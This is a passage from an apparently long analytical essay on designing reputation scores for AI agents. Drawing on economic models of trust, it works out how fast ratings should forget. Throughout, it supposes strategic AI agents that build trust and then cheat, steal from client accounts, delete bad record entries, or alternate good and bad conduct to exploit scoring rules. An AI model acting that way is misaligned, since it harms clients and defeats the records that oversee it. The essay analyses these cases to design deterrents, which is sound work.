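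An agent that exploits its reputation and later restores it would have to cheat when its record is clean and behave well when its record is flawed. Since an agent gives up less by behaving well when trust is high, this makes sense only if buyers trust the flawed record at least as much as the clean one. Buyers can't see the order of the agent's actions, so they would treat every record with one bad action the same way. The agent would then have no reason to clean its record. It would do better either by cheating again straight away or by always keeping one bad action in the window.

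A strategic agent therefore gives up a clean record at most once. A buyer who sees a clean record and doesn't know how long the agent has been active should put the chance of cheating in this round at no more than (1 − δ)(1 − π)/π. If 10% of agents are honest (π = 0.1), this limit is 9% for δ = 0.99 and 0.9% for δ = 0.999.

Pei extends the results to records with a small error rate, and to markets where a buyer occasionally sees the full order of past actions. If conduct comes in more than two grades, it can help to publish only the number of fully good actions. Buyers who could see that a lapse was mild might forgive it. If the record lumps all lapses together, an agent that lapses may as well choose the most profitable kind. Buyers then expect the worst kind of lapse and are more willing to withhold trust.

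### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The two models differ in what trusters see and in how trust affects what the trusted party gives up by behaving well. Pei also examines the other two combinations.

| | Good conduct costs less when trust is high | Good conduct costs more when trust is high |
|---|---|---|
| Trusters see only counts | Good conduct in almost all rounds if K is small | Cheating and rebuilding can pay, and some equilibria can be bad for the agent |
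| Trusters see the order | Some equilibria are bad for both sides if K is large | Liu and Skrzypacz's cycles |

Hiding the order is therefore not enough if trust makes cheating more tempting, as it does in Liu and Skrzypacz's case. Trust probably also makes theft more tempting for AI agents, since an agent that may only read a calendar can steal very little, while one with access to a company's payments can steal a lot.

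Pei's assumption suits work where the agent must invest before the customer commits. An agent might pay for a lot of computing to fit a program to one client's systems, and lose that money if the client cancels. A generic program costs less, and the agent can sell it to someone else. An agent that expects the client to cancel therefore has more reason to cheat by supplying the generic program.

The keeper of the record can at least choose whether to show the order of outcomes. Logs of AI agents' work usually carry timestamps, but a platform could publish only "48 good and 2 bad in the last 50 jobs". A score with exponential decay lets trusters partly work out when failures happened, because recent failures lower it more than old ones. At a decay factor of 0.98, a failure on the latest job has a weight of 1, and a failure 49 jobs earlier has a weight of 0.37.

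Trusters may also see what other trusters decided. If each truster sees only a limited number of the agent's past actions but sees everything that happened in the previous round, including the last truster's choice, they may copy one another. Pei has shown in other work that a patient agent can then end up with its worst payoff, even with honest types in the market. A platform that displays who has just hired an agent could create this problem.

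The possibility of honest types also matters for short windows. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), whose argument Pei summarises, study a trust game without honest types in which trusters see the agent's recent actions in order. Suppose they see the last two. The older action is about to drop out of the record, so it cannot affect the agent's future, and the agent has the same incentives whatever that action was. Trusters therefore have no reason to consider it. The same argument then applies to the newer action, so they ignore the whole record and the agent always cheats. This reasoning covers equilibria that survive when agents' payoffs vary slightly in ways that trusters can't see, which is a reasonable condition for a real market.

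*Essays on reputation and repeated games* examines memories that fade instead of ending abruptly. Each truster sees a random sample of past rounds, with older rounds less likely to be included. If memories fade faster than a threshold that is fairly easy to meet, the agent always does whatever benefits it most in the current round. This helps in the game where the result first appears. In that game, a mechanic's worry about looking dishonest can lead him to refuse expensive repairs that a car needs, and forgetting removes the worry. The result extends to some other reputation games, but in a trust game, cheating benefits the agent most in the current round.

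### What a short window cannot deter

Pei's guarantee requires a small K, repeated play and bounded gains from cheating. The agent must also be patient, which in the basic model means that the game is likely to continue after each round. Even then, the guarantee of good conduct excludes the first few rounds and the distant future, which the game is unlikely to reach. It therefore does not cover an agent that operates far longer than expected.

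The limit on gains matters most for late defection. Suppose buyers require a 90% chance of good conduct, the window covers nine rounds, δ is 0.99, c is 0.2 and v is 0.3. An honest seller earns 0.8 per round and an ordinary cheat earns 1. Now suppose one unusual job lets the seller steal much more.

In Pei's model, an agent can always recover its normal income by behaving well for K rounds. During those rounds it earns, at worst, −0.2 per round instead of 0.8. Over nine such rounds it loses about 8.6 after discounting, plus the 0.8 it would have earned by doing the unusual job honestly. A theft is therefore profitable if it is worth more than about 9.4. With a complete record, buyers could refuse to trust the agent for good. It would then earn 0.3 per round instead of 0.8, and the theft would have to be worth more than about 50 to be profitable. So a window that prevents frequent small cheating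 can greatly reduce how much a large theft must be worth to be profitable.

### Agents that delete their own entries

In all these models, the agent cannot tamper with the record. Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* lets a strategic agent pay to delete the record of an action, as when a seller offers a gift card to a customer who removes a bad review. This differs from the forgetting discussed so far because the agent chooses what disappears. Honest agents never delete anything. Trusters see the remaining entries but don't know how many are missing or how old the agent is.

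If deletion costs less than good conduct, the agent still has a reason to build a reputation. Trusters rely more on agents with longer good records, and an agent with a long enough record can earn more than a known honest agent. But an agent that expects to stay in the market for a very long time earns almost nothing over the whole game.

The agent can always cheat, delete the entry and keep the record it already has, so it will do good work only if each additional good entry raises its future income enough to make up for the extra cost. Because its income has an upper limit, only a finite number of good entries are worth earning.

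Deletion also makes short records suspicious. A record with ten good entries might belong to a young honest agent or to an old strategic one that has deleted hundreds of entries about its cheating. When agents tend to survive longer, old strategic ones become more common and each additional good entry improves an agent's reputation less, so a record has to be very long to be convincing.

Under Pei's formulas, the two requirements can be far apart. Suppose 10% of agents are honest, trusters require a 50% chance of good conduct, and an agent's payoff falls by 0.5 when it behaves well and by 0.1 when it deletes an entry. The agent's overall discount factor is 0.99 and its expected life is 10,000 rounds. If it deleted its cheats from the beginning, it would be willing to earn at most 375 good entries, but a perfect reputation would take more than 4,700, so that plan cannot be part of an equilibrium.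 At the start, the agent must instead be willing to cheat and leave the cheat on its record, which ends its chances of being trusted. Its average payoff is at most about 0.001 per round, compared with 1 for an agent that everyone knows to be honest.

Honest agents suffer as well. If they have the same payoffs as strategic agents, they cannot earn more than this either, because a strategic agent could copy them. Trusters lose much less on average, because over the long run they do about as well as if they could see which agents were honest. Early trusters still have to be cautious with honest agents whose records are too short to be convincing.

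A shorter visible record would give honest newcomers less to catch up with. Pei tests this remedy in the first version of the paper by letting honest agents commit to showing only part of their history, such as half of their good entries. In the example game, no such policy helps a long-lived agent unless the share of honest agents is at least as high as the chance of good conduct that trusters require. If 10% of agents are honest and trusters require a 50% chance of good conduct, the long-lived agent still earns almost nothing.

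Deterring deletion works better. Pei (2026) shows in the *Online Appendix* that if deletion reduces a patient agent's payoff more than good conduct does, the agent never deletes anything and earns nearly the payoff of an agent known to be honest. Pei also shows that the original failure persists when only some customers leave reviews.

Another possible remedy is to publish the total number of jobs an agent has done, including those no longer on record. The failure depends on trusters mistaking an old agent for a young one, and they could easily spot an old agent if they saw 5,000 jobs but only ten remaining entries. A keeper that uses a window could publish this total and still forget old results.

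The problem can be worse when agents hire one another and all of them have records to protect. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies a large population in which agents meet at random and can all delete entries from their records. An agent's prospects never get worse, because it can always keep its present record by deleting new entries. It cooperates only when doing so improves those prospects considerably, which can happen only a limited number of times. That limit depends on the agent's patience, so if its expected life grows while its attitude to future payoffs stays the same, the share of rounds in which it cooperates falls towards zero.

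The same happens if agents can add false entries but not delete real ones, provided luck affects the record. If the record shows every action accurately, full cooperation is possible even when agents can invent as many good entries as they like. Each agent cooperates only if neither its own record nor its partner's contains a defection, and false entries cannot remove a real defection.

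## How fast should a score forget?

The trusters in Pei's models work out what an agent is likely to do next. They have less to work out in many real systems, where the keeper publishes an average of past ratings and agents with higher averages get more work or better prices. Simple arithmetic then shows how much an agent loses by defecting once and how that loss changes with the speed of forgetting.

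### What one defection costs

Suppose a good job counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and an agent with score R earns v × R on its next job, where v is the pay for a job at a perfect score. Under exponential decay with factor m per job, the new score is m times the old score plus (1 − m) times the latest result.

One cheat lowers the score by 1 − m on the next job, by m(1 − m) on the one after, by m²(1 − m) on the third, and so on. The agent values income k jobs ahead at δ^k of its amount, so its total loss is

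v[δ(1 − m) + δ²m(1 − m) + δ³m²(1 − m) + …] = vδ(1 − m)/(1 − δm).

With a window of T jobs, the score falls by 1/T and stays down for T jobs. The loss is then

(v/T)(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) = vδ(1 − δ^T)/(T(1 − δ)).

If δ is 0.95 and m is 0.9 (a half-life of 6.6 jobs), an agent that cheats once loses 0.095v/0.145, or about 0.66v. With a ten-job window, it would lose 0.76v.

An agent that did not discount at all would lose exactly v under either rule, because the drops of 1 − m, m(1 − m) and so on add up to 1, and so do T drops of 1/T. The speed of forgetting therefore affects only the timing of the loss. Slower forgetting spreads the loss over later jobs, which a discounting agent cares less about, so a longer memory always means a smaller loss for such an agent. The loss is largest, at δv, when only the latest job counts.

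| Loss from one cheat | Only the latest job counts | m = 0.5 (half-life 1 job) | m = 0.9 (6.6 jobs) | m = 0.98 (34 jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | 0.80v | 0.67v | 0.29v | 0.07v |
| δ = 0.95 | 0.95v | 0.90v | 0.66v | 0.28v |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.99v | 0.98v | 0.91v | 0.66v |

The speed of forgetting matters a great deal for an impatient agent and much less for a patient one, but no entry in the table reaches v. If an agent earns $100 per job at a perfect score and a client gives it access to an account holding $5,000, taking the money pays at any speed. This is because the score is an average, so one bad job is only one entry among many. In Pei's example, buyers withheld trust for as long as they could see the lapse, so a nine-round window could deter a theft worth almost twelve rounds of honest income. A rule that excludes an agent after one bad entry can take away even more income.

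### How a lifetime average invites late defection

*Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management* (Fan, Tan and Whinston, 2005) analyzes a further weakness of the lifetime average in a model of online auctions. After each sale, a seller decides whether to ship the goods it advertised or inferior ones that cost it less. Buyers' bids rise in proportion to the seller's score.

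On the 0-to-1 scale used here, an agent that cheats on job n under a lifetime average loses v(δ/n + δ²/(n + 1) + …). With δ at 0.95, the loss is 3.0v on the first job, 0.91v on the tenth, 0.16v on the hundredth and 0.02v on the thousandth. Early losses can exceed v because a bad first job never leaves the average. Under exponential decay at 0.9, the agent loses 0.66v whichever job it cheats on, so the lifetime average is the stronger deterrent only for the first 16 jobs.

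If cheating gains the agent half of v, then under the lifetime average the agent does 24 good jobs and cheats on every job after that. The scoring rule alone causes this late defection, because the reward for good conduct shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same. It happens even without a known last job or any doubt about the agent's type.

Under exponential decay, the agent faces the same choice on every job, whatever its score and however long its record. It either never cheats or always does. If g is the gain from a cheat, and g is less than δv, the agent stays honest when

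m < (δv − g)/(δ(v − g)).

For δ = 0.95, a gain of 0.5v requires m below 0.947, a half-life of about 13 jobs. A gain of 0.7v requires a half-life of about five jobs, and a gain of 0.9v about one. (Fan and colleagues use ratings from −1 to +1, so in their version a bad rating moves the score twice as far and the limits on m are looser.)

The result weakens if the agent secretly plans to take a new name after a certain job. With m at 0.9 and a gain of 0.5v, such an agent cheats on its last ten jobs under the old name, because too few jobs remain for the lower score to outweigh the gain. The half-life would have to be less than one job to limit the cheating to the last job.

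### When income does not follow the score in proportion

The ceiling of v depends on income falling by the same number of percentage points as the score. Customers may react more sharply, for instance by hiring nobody with a score below 90%.

A smoother case shows how the best speed of forgetting changes. Suppose income is v times the fifth power of the score, so that a score of 90% earns 59% of full income and a score of 80% earns 33%. An agent with a clean window cheats once and then behaves well. The table gives the agent's loss as a multiple of v.

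| Window | 1 job | 5 jobs | 10 jobs | 20 jobs | 50 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.81 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| δ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.89 | 3.12 | 2.76 | 1.69 |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.26 | 3.88 | 4.08 | 3.76 |

Losses now exceed one job's income, but they can never exceed 5v, because income near a perfect score falls at most five times as fast as the score. The best window is in the middle of the range, at 5 jobs for the least patient agent, 9 for the middle one and 20 for the most patient. A longer window makes the drop in the score smaller but longer-lasting, and with this income curve even a small drop lowers income.

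In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) studied this trade-off in general, looking for the window that makes honesty the seller's best policy over the widest range of conditions. Longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful, as in the example, but higher-quality sellers less truthful. The best window is therefore longer for more patient sellers and shorter for higher-quality ones.

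The effect of quality is less intuitive. One possible reason, in terms of the table, is that a better seller usually has more income to lose and so needs less patience to stay honest. A seller that earns $100 per job resists a $160 theft with a δ of only 0.8 if the window is five jobs, but not if it is twenty. A seller that earns $40 per job resists the same theft only if it is patient and the window is long. At δ = 0.99, it would lose $130 under the five-job window and $163 under the twenty-job one. A keeper who picks one window for both the impatient $100 seller and the patient $40 seller will therefore fail to deter one of them.

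Aperjis and Johari assume a fixed buyer response to each score and work out how the seller will behave. They do not solve for an equilibrium, in which buyers would also consider what a score implies about the seller's next move. Fan and colleagues make the same simplification. It may describe hurried customers well enough, but it means that buyers react to a score the same way whatever the window. In a real market, buyers might learn that a 95% score over ten jobs means something different from 95% over a thousand.

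### Jobs of different value

An agent can also build its score on cheap jobs and cheat on an expensive one. Fan and colleagues find that faster forgetting is always at least as good as slower forgetting when all sales have the same value. This doesn't hold when values vary, because faster forgetting lets a seller who cheats on a valuable item repair their score with a few cheap sales.

In a simulation, sellers made 100 sales each, with item values drawn evenly from a range. Sellers cheated least often when m was between 0.59 and 0.65, a half-life of about a sale and a half. When an occasional item was very expensive, the best m was around 0.5, and the best m rose as values became more uneven. Cheating rose too, so choosing the best single forgetting speed was not enough to prevent it.

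Using two speeds worked better. The score moved slowly after honest sales, with m at 0.85, and fast after a cheat, with m between 0.3 and 0.45. Over 20 sales of uneven value, sellers then cheated fewer than 1.2 times on average. Sellers in this model always cheat on the final sale, so they cheated fewer than 0.2 times on average before it.

Even two speeds of forgetting failed against what the paper calls "value sniping", in which a seller cheats on an unusually valuable item. In the test, 19 of 20 items were worth the same and one was worth more. The chance that the seller cheated on the special item rose quickly with its value. Cheating was most likely when that item came 16th, because the seller had few later sales to lose. It was also more likely when the item came 4th than when it came 10th, because the seller had time to rebuild its score. An extra penalty proportional to the item's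 excess value reduced the cheating considerably. This penalty changes the size of the entry rather than the speed of forgetting, and Fan and colleagues had not tested how it would affect ordinary trade.

### When ratings are noisy

The analysis so far has assumed that a good job always earns a good rating. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) drops this assumption and also lets buyers reason about the seller. The seller auctions one item per period and decides after payment whether to make an effort, at cost c. A buyer is dissatisfied with probability α if the seller makes the effort and with a higher probability β if not. Buyers see how many of the N ratings on the seller's profile are negative. Each new rating replaces one of the N at random, so the profile only roughly matches a window of recent sales.

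In the best equilibrium, a seller with no negative ratings always makes the effort. Each negative rating makes the seller less likely to make the effort, and buyers expect this and bid less. The seller's highest attainable profit does not depend on N. It is the same whether the profile shows only the latest rating or summarises thirty, and publishing the seller's entire history would not raise it.

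The reason is that buyers' reactions adjust to the length of the record. Effort costs the seller c and lowers the chance of a bad rating by β − α, so it is worthwhile only if a bad rating reduces later income by at least c/(β − α). In one of Dellarocas's illustrations, effort costs 1, the item sells for up to 1.5, and buyers are dissatisfied with 10% of careful sales and with every careless one. A bad rating must therefore cost the seller at least 1.11 in later income. With N = 1, the reaction is severe but short, and the seller's chance of making an effort drops to 18% until a good rating arrives. With N = 30, each bad rating lowers that chance by only about 3 percentage points but stays on the profile much longer, so the total loss is the same.

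A careful seller also pays this penalty on the 10% of its sales that go wrong by bad luck. The penalty averages 0.11 per sale and cuts its profit from 0.35 to 0.24. If 5% of buyers also click the wrong button, profit falls to 0.18. Noise lowers profit far more here than any choice of window.

*Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (Dellarocas, 2005), the published version, keeps the finding that the length of the history makes no difference to maximum efficiency. This requires high enough profit margins, and the minimum margin rises with N. With a δ of 0.999 and the other numbers above, the guarantee ends at 214 ratings. Length also matters if sellers can easily change names, because new sellers must then start with the worst possible profile to keep everyone with a bad rating from starting again. Working off thirty negative ratings costs a newcomer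 about 14% of the lifetime profit of a seller that starts clean, compared with less than 0.5% for one rating.

The best equilibrium is fragile, too. With N = 1, it requires a seller with a bad rating to slack off exactly as often as buyers expect, even though that seller has the same incentives as one with a good rating. Bhaskar and Thomas's argument rules out such behaviour if sellers' payoffs vary slightly. Dellarocas's model also has worse equilibria, including one in which no seller ever makes an effort.

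#### Publishing ratings in batches

A keeper can reduce noise by waiting to publish ratings. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, finds that if ratings are noisy and margins are high enough, updating a profile only once every k sales, with a summary of the last k ratings, can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating immediately. This is consistent with the earlier result, which covered only systems that publish the history or its most recent part without delay.

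Suppose 10% of good jobs get bad ratings. An honest agent then has a 65% chance of at least one bad rating in ten jobs, but only a 1.3% chance of four or more. If customers see ratings in batches of ten and react only to four or more bad ones, they will rarely punish an honest agent.

The drawback of a longer wait between updates is that a fraudulent seller has more chances to cheat before anyone finds out, according to a research summary from the R. H. Smith School of Business. Dellarocas derives formulas for the best interval from this trade-off. The delay is a serious problem for late defection, since an AI agent that finishes hundreds of jobs between two updates could cheat on all of them at its old score.

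### The rating that produces the most effort

In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2020) ask which possible rating would make a worker try hardest. The worker's output is the sum of effort, ability and luck. Nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's ability, which drifts over time. Employers use a rating whose formula they know to predict the worker's output, and they pay in advance for the output they expect.

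In the averaging formulas, customers respond just as strongly to a score that forgets everything after one job as to a score based on fifty. But Hörner and Lambert's employers respond to a rating only as far as it helps them predict output. A rating that jumps with every result would be a poor guide to ability, so employers would mostly ignore it and the worker would have no reason to try. The worker would also have no reason to try if the rating revealed ability perfectly, because extra effort could no longer change anyone's opinion.

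The best rating adds the rater's estimate of the worker's ability to an "incentive state", which discounts past results at the worker's own discount rate. For a worker who discounts by 5% a week, the weight of a result in the incentive state halves every 13.5 weeks. A patient worker's rating should therefore be more persistent than accurate prediction alone requires, while an impatient worker's rating should react quickly to good work.

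Because the two components generally fade at different speeds, no single half-life reproduces the best rating. If ability changes slowly and the worker is very impatient, an old success is mostly evidence of ability and no longer motivates the worker, so the rater may subtract it from the rating. A good year then raises the rating at first and lowers it later, as when a manager measures this year's sales against last year's. Adding random noise to the rating always reduces effort.

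The best speed also depends on whether old ratings stay visible. In a 2015 draft, Hörner and Lambert measure time so that ability drifts back to average at a rate of 1. The incentive state decays at the worker's discount rate if employers see only the current rating, and at the square root of that rate if they see all past ratings. Showing past ratings therefore doubles the speed of decay to 0.5 when the discount rate is 0.25, but halves it to 2 when the discount rate is 4.

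This theory models a worker who chooses how much effort to make. It doesn't include large thefts or agents that already plan to defect, so it is a better guide to keeping an agent diligent than to stopping late defection.

### Choosing a half-life

A designer who wants a half-life that deters cheating first needs the ratio of g, the most an agent could gain from one defection, to v, its pay for one job. If customers' spending is proportional to the score and g exceeds v, no half-life will deter cheating, but a tighter limit on what the agent can reach in a single job would help.

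If customers react more sharply than that, the designer needs to know how much more sharply, particularly near the top of the scale, where most established agents sit. The strength of that reaction determines the largest theft the score can deter and whether a longer memory helps or hurts.

The agent's patience also matters, and the designer has to measure it per job. An agent that completes a thousand jobs a day may have a δ very close to 1 even if its operator barely plans beyond the month. For a gain of 0.5v and proportional income, the longest half-life that deters defection is about 13 jobs at δ = 0.95 and about 68 at δ = 0.99. A designer who is unsure of δ can choose the shorter half-life, but this discards more evidence about reliable agents and makes it easier to repair a score with cheap jobs.

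Finally, the designer needs to know how many defections reach the record. Suppose customers are dissatisfied with every bad job and 10% of good ones, but only half of dissatisfied customers report it, and the keeper counts silence as approval. Cheating on a job then lowers its expected rating by 0.45 instead of 1, and every loss in the proportional case is multiplied by 0.45. The largest possible loss is less than 0.45v, so a theft worth 0.5v is profitable at every half-life. If every dissatisfied customer reported, cheating would lower the expected rating by 0.9, and at δ = 0.95 a half-life of ten jobs would be short enough to deter the same theft.

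## Should good and bad conduct be forgotten at the same speed?

A longer memory weakens deterrence when customers' spending is proportional to an averaged score. The opposite holds if trusters react to the bad entry itself. Suppose they refuse any agent with a bad entry from the last K periods and treat all other agents alike. An agent that normally earns v per period then loses that income for K periods after a defection:

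v(δ + δ² + … + δ^K) = vδ(1 − δ^K)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95, a defection costs the agent about 7.6v if the exclusion lasts K = 10 periods, 14.9v if K = 30, and 19v if it is permanent. Under the proportional score, the loss could never exceed 0.95v. At δ = 0.99, an exclusion of 70 periods costs just over 50v, which is enough to deter an agent that earns $100 per period from stealing $5,000. At δ = 0.95, the same theft is profitable even if nobody ever hires the agent again.

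Under this rule, a bad entry counts for K periods and a good one never counts. K has to measure time, because an exclusion counted in jobs would never end. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't come back under a new name.

The longer memory also keeps honest agents excluded for longer when they fail by accident. An honest agent that fails in 1% of its working periods spends about 9% of its time excluded if K is 10 and 23% if K is 30. If exclusion is permanent, the agent eventually loses all its business.

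### Whether trusters will keep to the exclusion

The formula assumes that trusters refuse the agent for the full K periods. But each truster cares only about her own deal, so she will refuse only if she expects the deal to leave her worse off. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018), an earlier version of the work that Pei summarised, examines this problem in a credit market. All borrowers are alike, each lender meets a given borrower only once, and a few defaults are accidents.

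Suppose a deliberate default gains the borrower 3v, the exclusion lasts ten periods and δ is 0.95. These numbers are invented and leave out the effect of later accidents. A borrower with a clean record repays, because default would cost him 7.6v. A borrower whose old default is about to leave the record would lose just as much by defaulting again, so a lender who can see the date of the old default will lend to him. The exclusion then unravels one period at a time, as the two-action record did in Pei's summary, until nobody can lend safely.

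Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to tell lenders only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last K periods. In the example, a borrower who defaulted one period ago will be excluded for another nine periods anyway. A second default would add only one distant period, worth about 0.6v today, so he would take the 3v. Borrowers in the first four periods of exclusion would default again, and those in the other six would repay. A lender who can't tell them apart should expect a 60% chance of repayment. If she needs 80%, she refuses them all, and the exclusion lasts its full length.

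If loans are so profitable that 60% is good enough, the exclusion may have to last longer than deterrence alone requires. Bhaskar and Thomas also find equilibria in which lenders sometimes lend to people with bad records. Some of these borrowers default again, which keeps the group risky enough to make other lenders hesitate. A small cost of applying for a loan also helps, because borrowers who plan to default have more reason to pay it, which makes lenders suspicious of applicants with bad records.

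This suggests that a notice such as "at least one failure in the last 90 days" could support excluding an AI agent, while a log with timestamps would undermine that exclusion.

### Agents whose quality changes

Permanent exclusion can destroy a market. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) model sellers whose quality changes at random, for example when management changes. Each new draw of quality is good with probability μ. A good product is worth θ to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and selling costs the seller 1. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, learn its quality after the purchase and report it truthfully.

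If μθ is less than 1, the average seller is not worth dealing with. A seller that has just received a bad report is certainly bad. It may improve later, so the chance that it is good rises from zero towards μ, but never exceeds μ, so buyers never have a reason to return. Every seller turns bad sooner or later, and one sale while bad shuts it out permanently. With unlimited records, trade therefore shrinks to nothing, even if buyers know every seller's quality at the start.

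The remedy is to remember bad reports for a long but finite time and good reports only briefly. Suppose 40% of sellers are good, a good product is worth 2, quality changes every 100 days on average, and each seller has a chance to sell about every ten days. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas then imply that trade can continue if bad reports stay visible for at least 5 days, and that the total gains are largest when they stay visible for about 69 days.

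A seller whose bad report has just expired after 69 days has only a 20% chance of being good. A buyer who knew this would refuse to trade. But she cannot tell this seller apart from others with empty records, and about 80% of the sellers remaining in the market are good. The market then achieves about 63% of the gains possible if buyers could always see each seller's current quality.

Deleting old bad reports helps because someone has to test whether a seller has recovered. A buyer who does this bears the whole risk, but her report is useful to every later buyer. If she can see the seller's old bad report, she leaves the testing to others.

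Long-lasting good reports do harm because they separate good sellers from those with empty records, who are then worse on average, and buyers may stop dealing with them. In the example, good reports can last at most about 16 days when bad ones last 69 days. The harm compounds because a good report brings sales and those sales bring new good reports, so a good seller can stay out of the empty-record group for far longer than any single report lasts.

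In the basic model, sellers don't choose their quality and care only about the current sale, so the 69 days has nothing to do with deterrence. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo extend the model to patient sellers who can make an effort to stay good. The same kind of rule still works, but under narrower conditions and only if the effort required is small enough. When the average seller is worth dealing with, unlimited records don't stop trade, but hiding some old bad reports still increases the gains from trade.

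### Failures that are partly bad luck

Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, also favour forgetting defaults under some conditions, but they would keep records of good conduct. In their model, entrepreneurs need a new loan for each project. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed. Risky ones succeed more often if they work hard, but can still fail. A default therefore proves that an entrepreneur is risky, but not that he shirked.

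Suppose a project costs 1 and returns 2 if it succeeds. Effort costs a risky borrower 0.32 and raises his chance of success from 40% to 80%. If lenders know he is risky, they must charge at least 1.25 to break even, which leaves him 0.75 if he succeeds. Effort then gains him 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, which is less than it costs, so he won't make the effort. Nobody lends to him, because a loan without effort loses money. If the record hides his default and half of the borrowers who look like him are safe, lenders can charge 1.11. Effort then gains him about 0.36, so both the effort and the loan are worthwhile.

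Forgetting thus gives the borrower a cheaper loan and usually a reputation to protect. It also makes the first default less harmful to him, so he has less reason to make an effort beforehand. Elul and Gottardi find that the benefit tends to be larger when effort is a light burden and risky borrowers are not too common. If effort is a heavy burden, the best policy is to forget nothing. Lenders would never choose to ignore a default they can see, so a regulator has to impose the forgetting.

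If effort guarantees success, a default can come only from misbehaviour, and Elul and Gottardi show that forgetting it never helps in that case. A deliberate theft by an AI agent is closer to this case than to a project that failed despite honest effort.

### Why the recommendations differ

| | Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo | Elul and Gottardi | Bhaskar and Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents differ | Quality changes over time | Some are permanently riskier | They are all alike |
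| Why an agent fails | It is currently bad | Low effort or bad luck | Choice or accident |
| What forgetting achieves | Buyers try sellers that may have recovered | Failed borrowers get cheaper loans and have reason to make an effort | Exclusion can end, and hidden dates keep it in force until then |
| Treatment of good records | Delete them quickly if average quality is low | Keep them | The record shows only whether there was a recent default |

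The sharpest disagreement is over whether to forget good records. Elul and Gottardi propose keeping successes forever while forgetting defaults, but Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that this would end trade in their own model when average quality is low. The results differ because an agent with an empty record is worth more in one model than in the other. In Elul and Gottardi's most favourable case, even a risky borrower is worth financing as long as he makes an effort, and new borrowers keep arriving. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's low-quality market, the average seller is worth less than it costs to serve the buyer, and no newcomers replace the sellers that drop out.

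AI agents could fit either description. If an operator replaces the model behind an agent, an old failure may describe a system that no longer exists, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's reason for deleting it applies. If the same strategic agent is still running and chose to steal, it has neither recovered nor been unlucky. The only remaining argument for eventually letting it return is Bhaskar and Thomas's, that a finite exclusion already deters misconduct and a longer one would punish accidents too heavily. A record keeper that can tell fraud from ordinary failure therefore has good reason to remember fraud for longer.

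### What happens when credit bureaus delete defaults

In consumer credit, US law requires credit bureaus to remove a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. David Musto's 2004 study used credit-bureau data to follow people before and after the removal. Elul and Gottardi report that, for people with few other problems on file, credit scores rose by 19% and credit card limits by $1,800 when the bankruptcy disappeared. The effect was smaller for the rest. The American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015) reproduces Musto's results for people whose bankruptcies left their files in 1997 and 1998. The number of new cards they obtained jumped in the months after removal.

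The jump shows that lenders had been using the ten-year-old entry and could not recover the information elsewhere, since people do not become much more reliable in the month when it expires. Musto also found that borrowers whose bankruptcy entries had expired later defaulted more often than people with similar scores who had never gone bankrupt. The entry still helped predict default after ten years, and deleting it made some borrowers look safer than they were.

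Musto concluded that the law was harmful. Elul and Gottardi reply that their model predicts a higher default rate even when forgetting raises total welfare, because the policy works by mixing risky borrowers with safe ones. The higher default rate therefore doesn't show whether deletion is worthwhile.

Sweden is a closer test of the length of memory, because the period for reporting defaults became shorter there. Marieke Bos and Leonard Nakamura found that lenders then set stricter standards for people with poor histories, and that both defaults and total credit rose. Defaults may have risen because borrowers had less to fear from defaulting, or because riskier people were now getting loans. Only the first would be a failure of deterrence. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also cite research by Andres Liberman and co-authors on the deletion of default records in Chile as evidence that changes in retention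 rules significantly affect access to credit.

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. More than 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in 2007 limited how long the bureaus could report defaults. On average, these countries had more private credit relative to the size of their economies than the few whose bureaus reported defaults forever, according to Elul and Gottardi. Many other differences between the countries could explain the gap.

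### Agents that alternate between good and bad conduct

Forgetting bad conduct lets an agent regain trust, and a strategic agent may then defect again. In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White call an agent that does this repeatedly a "con-man". They prove that it can indefinitely exploit several well-known scoring rules, including the Beta score without forgetting and FIRE, which gives recent conduct exponentially more weight.

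These rules fail because the amount of good conduct needed to make up for a defection does not keep rising. Under exponential decay, the system stores only the current score, so two agents with the same score recover equally fast, even if one has defected once and the other fifty times. The lifetime average has a similar weakness, since the fiftieth defection takes no more good jobs to offset than the first.

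Salehi-Abari and White propose an adaptive rule that lets an agent regain trust after a defection, but each defection raises the amount of good conduct required, without limit. They prove that no fixed cycle of good and bad conduct can exploit this rule forever. The rule would also hurt an honest agent that sometimes fails by accident, because each accident would make the next recovery longer. Over a long enough life, such an agent would come close to being permanently excluded.

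#### Counting bad entries

A simpler approach is to count an agent's bad entries and stop trusting it once the count reaches a limit. Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao (2014), in *Variable temptations and black mark reputations*, study this rule when the gain from betrayal varies between encounters. Only the agent knows the size of the current temptation. Trusters see how many "black marks" it has from past betrayals, and it permanently loses all business when it reaches the limit.

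In an example based on their equations, good conduct earns the agent 1, and betrayal earns it an extra amount between 0 and 20, with all values equally likely. After each round, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving to the next, and every betrayal leaves a mark. A truster trusts the agent only if the chance of good conduct is at least 50%.

| Marks that end all trust | Chance of good conduct with no marks | With one mark | With two marks |
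|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | No trust | No trust |
| 2 | 56% | 74% | No trust |
| 3 | 46% | 56% | 74% |

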